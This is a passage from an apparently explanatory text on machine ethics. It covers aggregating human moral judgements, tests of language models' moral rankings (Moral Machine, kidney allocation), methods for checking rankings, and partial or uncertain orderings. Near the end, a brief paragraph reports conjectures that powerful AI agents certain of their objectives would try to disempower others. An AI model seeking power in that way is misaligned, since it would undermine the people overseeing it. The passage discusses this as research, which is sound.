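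Averaging people's weights can also produce a result that the majority opposes. Suppose six people put a weight of 1 on sparing the young, and four put a weight of −2 on it. The average is −0.2, so the car would spare the old. In this model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, so they have more influence over the result.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. But this comparison tests only the averaging step, and the individual models may describe people poorly because each person had answered only about 14 questions. In the researchers' simulation, 30 answers per person led to the right winner 84.3% of the time.

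*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a more basic question: how could anyone know whether the system's decision is in fact moral?

### The option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine's dilemmas never let visitors answer that a victim's sex or age shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people look more discriminatory than they are. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain on how to program self-driving cars. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose to treat both equally did so.

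In another study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of people preferred a car programmed to consider only factors such as the number of victims to one that also considered age, sex and status. They point out that if the website had forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the wording favoured equality because the other two answers mentioned killing and the equal option did not. When Bigman and Gray used a more neutral wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex.

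The reply also includes unpublished data from the website, where 585,531 users could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Equality was the most common setting for sex and fitness, which fits the weak preferences in the main experiment, but not for age. The only clear conflict was over social status, where users' choices had favoured executives but their slider settings favoured equality. However, the sliders started at an estimate of each user's own preference, which may have pulled their answers towards their earlier choices.

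Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "treat them equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. They replaced it with three definite rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants chose an impartial rule 90% of the time when the victims differed in sex and 74% when they differed in status, but only 41% when they differed in age. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules.

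For sex, then, the forced choices gave a misleading picture. Age is a real disagreement, and a different questionnaire won't remove it.

Germany has restricted these choices without taking a vote. According to Awad and colleagues, a government ethics commission proposed rules in 2017 that put human life above animal life but prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. The rules leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. A car could follow them and still use a total ordering, as long as the ordering ranks a child and a pensioner equally. Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow public opinion on this, but they warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

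### Several rankings in one set of answers

A language model learns from text by millions of people and often from many raters' comparisons, so its answers may mix several rankings. Chawla and colleagues tested this with seven models, each with 35 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) or fewer. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two cities has more people, which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life, and which of two Moral Machine characters a car should sacrifice. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

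Their test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, then

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

If each item has a fixed score and a model adds independent random noise from the same distribution to every score, then a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

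Small violations can occur by chance, so the researchers simulated how large those would be, assuming only that a bigger difference in Borda counts never makes an item less likely to win. The models' violations were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task, and they were still larger when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

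This result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding of very few cycles in the largest models they tested, because strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter requirement than having no cycles. Their statistical model lets each outcome have its own spread, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single ordering. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. The model then predicts a choice of A over B 92% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test therefore rules out a single ordering with equal, independent noise, but not every model with a single ordering. Unequal spreads can't explain a true cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, however.

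Chawla and colleagues' own explanation is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each time a language model answers, it uses one of up to five rankings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(\theta_{kA} - \theta_{kB}\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of answers that come from ranking $k$, $\theta_{kA}$ is A's score in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of answering by a coin toss.

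The researchers also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, using dilemmas with one victim on each side. It split them into three components:

| Share of comparisons | Whom the ranking protects |
|---|---|
| 59% | children and pregnant women, ahead of executives and criminals |
| 26% | law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, ahead of children and pregnant women |
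| 15% | no clear pattern reported |

The 26% component largely reverses the 59% one. If the three rankings would spare a child over an executive 90%, 20% and 50% of the time, the pooled figure would be 66%, the same as if everyone mildly preferred the child. Even the citizen-assembly retraining, which taught a model to reproduce the share of votes on each question, would keep the 66% but not record which answers tend to come from the same people.

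The percentages are shares of comparisons, not people, so they could reflect either groups of people who disagree or individuals who sometimes favour the vulnerable and sometimes status.

The language models differed widely on the same task. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the answers and 5 if five rankings have equal shares.

| Who answered | Effective number of rankings |
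|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Humans | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the largest human component (rank correlation 0.68), so nothing in it matches the 26% component, which favours status. Gemma 3 12B matches neither of the main human components, and its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's (0.06), although Google made both models. Some pairs of models had similar overall rankings but components that disagreed, while others had components that agreed despite different overall rankings.

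To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers used the mixture to predict choices within pairs they had left out of the fitting. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

The half-lives suggest another reading, because different values can't explain conflicting rankings on a question of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population in some components and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, which could also explain some of the moral components.

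They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together, that the formula for turning scores into choices may be too simple, and that nobody has checked the components against independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 is doubtful. The fit for Qwen 2.5 was also unreliable. Gemma 4 31B is hard to explain with the theory, because it violates strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas even though the mixture finds only one ranking in its answers.

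## How can a ranking be checked against the range of human moral judgement?

People disagree about many moral questions, so there is no agreed set of correct answers to check a ranking against. One alternative is to count how many pairs of options the ranking puts in the order that most people would choose, though a ranking can match the majority on almost every pair and still contain a disastrous mistake.

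### One misplaced item in a thousand

A ranking of 1,000 actions contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose a ranking agrees with people about every pair, and someone then moves the worst action, poisoning a town's water, to the top. This changes only the 999 pairs that include the poisoning, or 0.2% of the total. Kendall's tau falls from 1 to 0.996 and Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.994, but a machine that always takes the highest-ranked available action will now poison the water whenever it can.

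Random testing could easily miss this. Among 500 pairs drawn at random, about one should include the poisoning, and there is a 37% chance that none will. A much better test is to ask people to compare each of the ten items at the top of the machine's ranking with each of the ten at the bottom. People would reverse ten of those 100 pairs.

Testers can also count serious errors more heavily. Swapping the first item with the second, the third with the fourth and so on reverses 500 pairs, so a simple count treats these trivial swaps as half as bad as putting the poisoning first. If each reversed pair is instead weighted by the number of places between its two items in people's own order, the swaps add up to 500 points and the poisoning error adds up to 499,500. This weighting measures seriousness only roughly, since two neighbouring items can be far apart morally. Asking people how bad each mistake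 would be is more direct.

### What the common measures miss

Scoring a ranking by how often it agrees with the majority counts a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. The score also depends on which test cases are used, so a tester can raise it by leaving out the questions that divide people.

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 4, 5 and 6 out of ten and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two agree about only one act. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on two OpenAI models that predicted how people would rate 60 situations. Their predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from those averages in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and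 bad acts too low. Such errors matter whenever a machine uses the size of its scores as well as their order.

A third measure compares the spread of answers. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The distance for a dilemma is the difference between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did:

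$$\Delta = \left|P_{\text{people}} - P_{\text{model}}\right|$$

Among the individual models, OpenAI's came closest to people's judgements, with an average distance of 0.25. Models were close to people where nearly everyone agreed, but the distance for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34 where people split almost evenly.

Some of that rise is unavoidable for any system that always gives the same answer. A system that always answers "acceptable" has a distance of 0.1 when 90% of people find something acceptable, and 0.5 when people split evenly. A ranking without ties also always gives the same answer, so its distance will rise as people disagree more, even if it matches the majority every time.

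People's and models' verdicts can also split in the same proportions for different reasons, and the two can then disagree about the next case. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models cited into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. The distance also cannot reveal separate rankings within one set of answers, like those that Chawla and colleagues found.

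Rates of indecision are hard to compare because they depend on the answers available. When McElfresh and colleagues let people toss a coin to decide who got a kidney, people chose the more popular patient 581 times, the less popular one 74 times and the coin 275 times. Leaving out the coin tosses gives the less popular patients 11% of the choices, and splitting the tosses evenly gives them 23%. In the group that had to choose a patient, the figure was 17%. Since neither correction reproduces the forced-choice result, people and machines need to have the same options before their rates of indecision can be compared.

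### Nine models and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, a paper presented in June 2026, applied several of these measures to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its dilemmas came from three earlier surveys, so the models could be compared with people who had answered the same questions.

One study began with 14 scenarios from McElfresh and colleagues that describe each patient by age, drinks per day and number of dependent children. The patients differ in one feature in nine scenarios and in more than one in the other five. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

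People went against the majority's choice in 17.3% of their answers. For eight of the models, the share of answers that went against the model's own usual choice ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). No overall figure is reported for the ninth, Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures measure how much the answers vary, not how well the models agree with people, since a model that always picked the patient most people rejected would score 0%.

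The models mostly sided with the majority on age and drinking, but they differed over dependents. When two patients were alike except that one had one child and the other had two, GPT-4o always chose the parent with two. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the parent with one child in 82% of its answers to one such question and 92% of its answers to another, although people generally favoured patients with more dependents.

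A model can give consistent answers without having a settled view. All 60 original runs put the questions in the same order, and Gemini 2.0 Flash departed from its usual choice of patient in only 2% of its answers. When the researchers shuffled the questions, it changed its preferred patient in 43% of the scenarios.

Next, each model compared the eight kinds of patient from the survey by Freedman and colleagues, in 30 runs of all 28 pairs. The researchers ranked the patients by how many comparisons they won. Every model agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two. These are the four in the middle:

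| Place | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 70, light drinker, healthy |
| 4 | 70, light drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 70, light drinker, past cancer |
| 5 | 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 70, light drinker, healthy | 30, heavy drinker, healthy |
| 6 | 70, light drinker, past cancer | 70, light drinker, past cancer | 30, heavy drinker, past cancer |

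Llama's order differs from people's on three of the 28 pairs (rank correlation 0.88), and DeepSeek's differs on one (0.98). Yet each model follows a rule that people reject. Llama ranks every light drinker above every heavy drinker, and DeepSeek ranks every younger patient above every older one, whatever their other features. People usually favour the young, but they rank a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks above a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer. DeepSeek's order differs from people's only on this pair, so a tester who checked a random half of the pairs would miss the difference half the time.

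The order can also depend on how a tester combines a model's answers. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranks the healthy 70-year-old light drinker above the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker if the tester counts wins. The order reverses if the tester instead uses the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers.

For the last comparison, the researchers used scenarios from Boerstler and colleagues, some with an obvious answer and some that had divided people. The models made the same choices as people in the obvious ones. In several of the divisive ones, most models chose the patient whom the majority of people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work, while people cared more about time on the waiting list. The models also often chose against a patient who had committed serious crimes, even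 if that patient had child dependents or drank less.

### Offering the coin, and retraining

The researchers then repeated the 14 scenarios with "flip a coin" as a third option. Most models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. The researchers also tried rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". This made some difference to Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

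Choosing the coin more often isn't always better. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o chose it almost every time when the researchers made their answers more random, but they also frequently wrote gibberish at that setting. People may also choose the coin for reasons unrelated to the patients. Hosseini suggests, in a university announcement of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, that they may not want to be responsible for the outcome.

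To see whether training could close the gaps, the researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions by each person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 58% to 77% on forced choices and from 45% to 66% on choices where the coin was an option. The models also learned to favour lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents about as strongly as people do.

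The models also learned to toss coins, but over 60% of their tosses were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the questions where the person had tossed a coin. This is not much better than chance. If people toss a coin 30% of the time, a model that tosses at random will be wrong on about 70% of its tosses. Some errors may be unavoidable, though, since a person who finds a question hard may toss a coin one day and choose a patient the next.

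### The highest score a ranking can get

A fixed ranking gives the same answer to a scenario every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* points out that Freedman and colleagues' program will always save the higher-scoring patient, even if many people would have chosen the other one. On the 14 scenarios, a ranking can therefore agree with at most about 83% of individual answers, because the other 17% went against the majority. To reach that maximum, it would have to side with the majority in every scenario. If the majority's choices don't form a ranking, the highest possible agreement is below 83%.

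If every scenario split people 83 to 17, a machine that always chose the majority's preferred patient would agree with a randomly chosen person 83% of the time. A machine that reproduced the spread of opinion, by choosing each patient as often as people do, would agree only 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time. A tester therefore has to decide whether the machine should match individual answers as often as possible or represent the disagreement.

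The ceiling applies to a single ranking for everyone. In the kidney study, a small neural network trained on everyone's answers predicted 77% of forced choices, while separate networks trained on only 20 answers from each person predicted 82%. The test questions weren't exactly the same, but the gap in accuracy suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. Showing language models 20 of a person's answers did not consistently improve their predictions, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 60% to 54%.

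Calculating a ceiling is harder when only a few people have judged each case. If five people out of five choose A, the apparent ceiling is 100%, but a sixth might well choose B. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, deal with this by combining the votes on each case with a starting assumption about how often people disagree. With the simplest assumption, that every split is equally likely, five votes out of five imply that about 86% of people would choose A:

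$$\frac{5+1}{5+2} = 0.86$$

Lourie and colleagues instead estimate the starting assumption from the whole data set. They then work out the score a predictor would get if it was given the exact share of people who would choose each answer, but not which people would choose it.

They applied the method to 10,000 pairs of short actions, such as asking a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library or putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the estimated ceiling was 0.85, people scored 0.80 and the best model scored 0.78. On 32,000 longer stories from the Reddit forum, the ceiling was 0.71, people scored 0.49 and the best model scored 0.31. Models have improved greatly since 2020, but better models can't raise the ceilings, which come from disagreement between people.

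Lourie and colleagues also separate disagreement among people from a model's uncertainty about their judgements. When a model gives an answer a 50% probability, this can mean that people are evenly split, or that they would all agree but the model can't predict which answer they would give. To distinguish the two cases, Lourie and colleagues had their models predict a range of possible splits instead of a single probability.

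### Larger models and the average person

If larger models automatically came closer to human judgement, checking would matter less. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 75 versions of language models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Each faced 5,000 or 10,000 self-driving car dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. Takemoto calculated how strongly each of the nine factors affected a model's choices and compared the nine results with those for the website's visitors:

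$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} \left(m_k - h_k\right)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the effect of factor $k$ on the model's choices and $h_k$ is its effect on people's. The distance $D$ was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to people. At that rate, a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto allowed for size, but nearly all the models came out within two years of each other.

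Different errors can produce the same distance. A model that reversed the visitors' 49-point preference for the young and matched them on everything else would have a distance of 0.98, and so would a model that was off by about 33 points on all nine factors. For comparison, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found distances of 0.7 to 0.8 for models with around 70 billion parameters and 1.2 to 1.5 for those with one to three billion.

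The target is also a single average over all the visitors, so a model could match it perfectly and still fit none of the three groups of countries that Awad and colleagues found. Because the visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, a model must do the same to get the best score.

### Rating machine answers blind

Testers can also ask people to judge a machine's answers directly, without telling them who wrote them. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other, and the researchers had picked the best of 68 students' answers. Participants agreed with GPT-4 more often and rated its passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair and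 trustworthy. Only seven guessed beforehand that a machine might be involved.

The higher ratings participants gave GPT-4 are weak evidence about its moral ranking. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and participants were comparing explanations more than verdicts. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to GPT-4's writing style.

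Harder questions have produced similar ratings. Scientific American reports that 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and more trustworthy than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Style could have affected these ratings too. To reduce its influence, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model before asking it to write its own.

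People can often guess whether a moral judgement came from a person or a machine, even when the source is hidden. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two older OpenAI models, then asked 153 other people to identify the source and say whether they agreed. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with people's. But overall they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them.

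Both problems are smaller for a ranking, because a tester can show people the order of two options without an explanation. The result then depends on the order itself, and people have no writing from which to guess the source.

### Whose judgements, and at what moment

The studies in this section mostly sampled Americans, Reddit users and visitors to one website. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. In the kidney study, the people who set the standard weren't chosen for medical training, and nothing suggests that they were waiting for a transplant. A hospital would have good reason to survey doctors and patients as well, and to report each group's answers separately, because patients are so few that their views would barely affect a public average.

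Choosing a single expert removes the disagreement from the data, but experts still disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes this point about MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for refused treatments, which needs one definite answer for each training case and so can't learn from two ethicists who disagree.

The timing of people's answers also matters. First reactions show how people are likely to respond when they hear what a machine has done. But on a hard question, a first answer may be little more than a way to finish the task. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, eight people made difficult kidney allocation choices based on one prominent feature. One described being in "a spot of indecisiveness" and then deciding by how many years each patient would gain.

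Considered views are a better standard than initial reactions for a policy that will apply to many people, since the policy should remain acceptable to them as they learn more about it. Reflection can change the result, as it did in Caviola and colleagues' study of population ethics. However, whoever chooses the arguments that people reflect on can influence their conclusions. To avoid relying on either standard alone, testers can record people's answers before and after reflection and treat a pair of actions as unsettled if the majority view changes.

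### Checking the rescue boat

These studies suggest a procedure for checking a ranking:

1. List options the machine is likely to face, then add its highest- and lowest-scoring options and unusual quantities.
2. Ask people from every affected group to compare the options, and let them answer "equal" or "can't say". With 30 people from a group, a view that one member in ten holds has a 96% chance of appearing at least once.
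3. Ask how bad it would be for the machine to get each pair wrong.
4. Calculate the ceiling, which is the average share of people who gave the most common answer.
5. Count the ranking's errors, weight them by gravity and look at every grave one individually.
6. Return to the closely split pairs after people have had time to consider reasons on both sides.
7. If a language model produced the ranking, repeat the test with different wordings, question orders and writing tasks, since all of these can change its answers.

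The rescue boat program gives three points per person and one per dog. A tester adds two roofs to the original ones, one with four dogs and one with a child, and asks 100 people about the pairs below. All the figures are invented, and gravity is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| First roof or second roof | Program's choice | People choosing first / second / equal or can't say | Gravity of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
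| three adults or four dogs | first | 97 / 1 / 2 | 10 |
| three adults or one adult | first | 94 / 1 / 5 | 8 |
| three adults or one child | first | 58 / 27 / 15 | 4 |
| three adults or one dog | first | 98 / 1 / 1 | 10 |
| four dogs or one adult | first | 7 / 88 / 5 | 9 |
| four dogs or one child | first | 3 / 95 / 2 | 10 |
| four dogs or one dog | first | 90 / 1 / 9 | 2 |
| one adult or one child | equal | 4 / 61 / 35 | 3 |
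| one adult or one dog | first | 94 / 2 / 4 | 9 |
| one child or one dog | first | 98 / 0 / 2 | 10 |

The program gets three of the ten pairs wrong. Two of the errors are serious, because it sends the boat to four dogs before an adult or a child. Weighted by seriousness, the errors total 22 of 75 points, or 29%.

Giving each person 300 points corrects both grave errors. One of the ten pairs is still ranked wrongly, but it accounts for only 4% of the weight. If the designers instead gave a child 3.5 points and changed nothing else, they would correct the mild error between the adult and the child, but the two grave errors would remain, and these account for 25% of the weight.

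With 300 points per person, the program agrees with 84.7% of individual answers. The highest possible agreement is 87.3%, so most of the remaining disagreement is between the people themselves. The program treats one pair in ten as equal, which looks about right, since people answered "equal" or "can't say" 8% of the time. But one of the pairs it treats as equal is the adult and the child, where 61 people would save the child.

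The tester should re-examine the choice between three adults and one child, even though the program's choice matches the majority's. Suppose half of the 100 people live in a city and half on nearby islands. If 36 of the 50 city residents chose the adults, but only 22 of the 50 islanders did and 21 chose the child, the overall figure of 58% would combine a clear majority in the city with an almost even split on the islands. The tester should report the two groups separately and ask both again after they have heard each other's reasons.

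## What could a machine use in place of a single total ordering?

People in the rescue-boat check disagreed about whether to save three adults or one child, but a total ordering has to rank one rescue above the other or rank them as equal. A machine could instead leave the pair unranked, or keep several rankings and attach a probability to each. It could also combine the scores of several moral theories, or rule some actions out before it ranks the rest.

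### Leaving pairs unranked

A partial ordering can avoid a cycle by leaving some comparisons undecided. Eckersley suggests this as a response to the impossibility theorems, but proves that one undecided comparison is never enough.

Suppose that a list of principles requires the cycle

$$w_1 \le w_2 \le \dots \le w_n \le w_1$$

where at least one step is strict. A designer tries to leave only the last step open, so that the ordering doesn't compare $w_n$ with $w_1$. By transitivity, the remaining steps make $w_n$ at least as good as $w_1$, so the ordering does compare them after all. The same argument works for any other step, because the steps form a circle. At least two comparisons therefore have to stay open. Eckersley calls a principle "uncertainly satisfied" when the ordering leaves open a comparison that the principle would settle.

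The simplest theorem uses four populations: A (ten people at 100), B (the same ten at 101 and 1,000 more at 1), C (1,010 people at 2) and D (1,010 people at 3). If the designer leaves open only Quality's comparison between D and A, the other three conditions still make D better than A. If the designer also leaves open Inequality Aversion's comparison between B and C, the cycle disappears. But then neither A nor B can be ranked against C or D, which leaves four of the six pairs open.

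Another option gives up slightly less. Dominance Addition requires only that B is not worse than A, so an ordering that doesn't compare them fully satisfies it. If the designer leaves both that pair and Quality's pair uncompared, Quality is the only condition not fully satisfied. This depends on how Dominance Addition is worded, and Arrhenius's 2011 theorem rules out even orderings with gaps.

### Choosing between unranked options

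The machine still has to do something. Eckersley lists several possibilities and considers none of them ideal:

- **Do nothing.** This is also a choice, since a boat that waits leaves people on every roof.
- **Ask a person.** This works only if somebody is available in time.
- **Choose at random.** This gives both sides a chance, but is hard to defend if more thought would have settled the matter.
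- **Search for a clearly better action.** There may not be one.
- **Treat the options as equally good.** This brings back the problem of the free dictionary, where a small improvement to one option would have to make it the better of the two.
- **Research the question.** Only a very capable machine could do this.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a machine choosing from such a set must use hidden weights, break ties arbitrarily or defer to people, and that deferring becomes impractical when there are many decisions. A partial ordering does need some further way to choose, but even an arbitrary one can be better than a total ordering. If two patients need the same kidney and nobody can rank their claims, a lottery gives each of them a chance, while a score would favour the same patient every time.

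The machine also has to recognise which choices are hard. One common method keeps every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that this keeps too many options. In Wang's example, the method keeps both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because only the second meets the objective of providing cake.

Wang's alternative is to give the machine several scoring rules with slightly different weights and let it rank one option above another only if every rule scores it higher. In the example of the refused drug, the order of the three responses reversed when the weight on avoiding harm fell from 3 to 1.5. A machine with one rule at each of these weights would leave all three responses unranked against each other. Suppose a nurse then finds a milder drug that the patient will take, which scores 1 for avoiding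 harm and 2 for autonomy. Both rules put it first, even though hiding the original drug scores higher for avoiding harm.

Wang hasn't tested this design, which requires someone to choose the range of weights. Wang also accepts that the design will sometimes be unsuitable, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

Learning a partial ordering from people requires different data from learning scores. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a machine, because they may choose differently next time. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if people's choices are imperfect, a machine will reliably leave decisions to people only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty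 about what they want.

Gaps cause a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a machine's scoring rules value one person reaching the age of sixty at anything from half as much to twice as much as one person learning to read. It can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Certain | three people learn to read and three reach sixty |
| Coin toss | heads: eight people learn to read; tails: eight people reach sixty |

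The coin toss gives an average of four readers and four people reaching sixty, so it has the higher expected score under every rule. But for each result of the toss, at least one rule scores the certain plan higher. If reaching sixty gets double weight, the certain plan scores 9 and eight readers score 8. If it gets half weight, the certain plan scores 4.5 and eight people reaching sixty score 4. The machine would therefore choose the coin toss even though it would not rank either result above the certain plan.

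*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. Under Independence, if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when each is combined with the same chance of some third outcome. Under Negative Dominance, a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. Preferences with gaps over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy both principles.

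### Giving each ranking a probability

Eckersley's second proposal is to treat the correct ranking as unknown. The machine might give a 70% probability to A being better than B and 30% to B being better than A. Each possible ranking is a total ordering, so the impossibility theorems still apply, but in a weaker form.

Suppose that $n$ principles form a cycle. Every total ordering breaks at least one of them, so the probabilities of breaking each principle must add up to at least 1:

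$$P(\text{break } 1) + P(\text{break } 2) + \dots + P(\text{break } n) \ge 1$$

If all $n$ probabilities were below $1/n$, their sum would be below 1, so at least one principle is broken with probability $1/n$ or more.

At least one of the four population conditions must have at least a 25% chance of being broken. A designer can reach this minimum by giving equal probability to four rankings, each breaking a different condition. If the designer is certain of Egalitarian Dominance, one of the other three must have at least a one-in-three chance of being broken. The bound is much weaker for long cycles. A chain of 100 small steps from curing a serious illness to curing headaches requires only a 1% doubt about each step.

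With the four equally likely rankings, there is a 75% probability that B is at least as good as A, and the same is true of C and B, D and C, and A and D. If the machine always followed the more probable verdict on each pair, its preferences would form a cycle, as majority preferences do in Condorcet's example.

Eckersley suggests looking at all the options together instead. The machine could choose at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best. Or it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next one by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. In this example, each population comes first in one of the four rankings, so none leads and the machine would ask for supervision.

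These rules depend on how likely an action is to be best, but not on how bad it would be otherwise. If an action has a 60% chance of being slightly better than the alternative and a 40% chance of being an atrocity, it leads by 20 percentage points. A designer could fix this by averaging the scores from the different rankings, but then every action has a single number again and the original theorems apply in full.

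Eckersley also offers two conjectures about uncertainty and power, without proving them. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a set of theorems about power-seeking, arguing that facts about most possible value functions reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Uncertainty might not remove the motive to seek power, since money or computing power could be useful under every ranking that the machine considers possible.

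### Weighing moral theories

The uncertainty may be about which moral theory is right. A designer can give each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief in it or the share of people who accept it. The simplest rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i C_i\, W_i(a)$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $W_i(a)$ is the score that the theory gives to action $a$.

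*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses a version of the trolley problem with three options. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only people whom the agent harms, and treats pushing as especially bad. The table uses the paper's scores, with ten people on the main track and equal credence in the two theories.

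| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Average | Average with deontological scores × 10 | Average with utilitarian scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 | −7 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | **−1.5** | −6 | −10.5 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −5 | **−5** | −50 |

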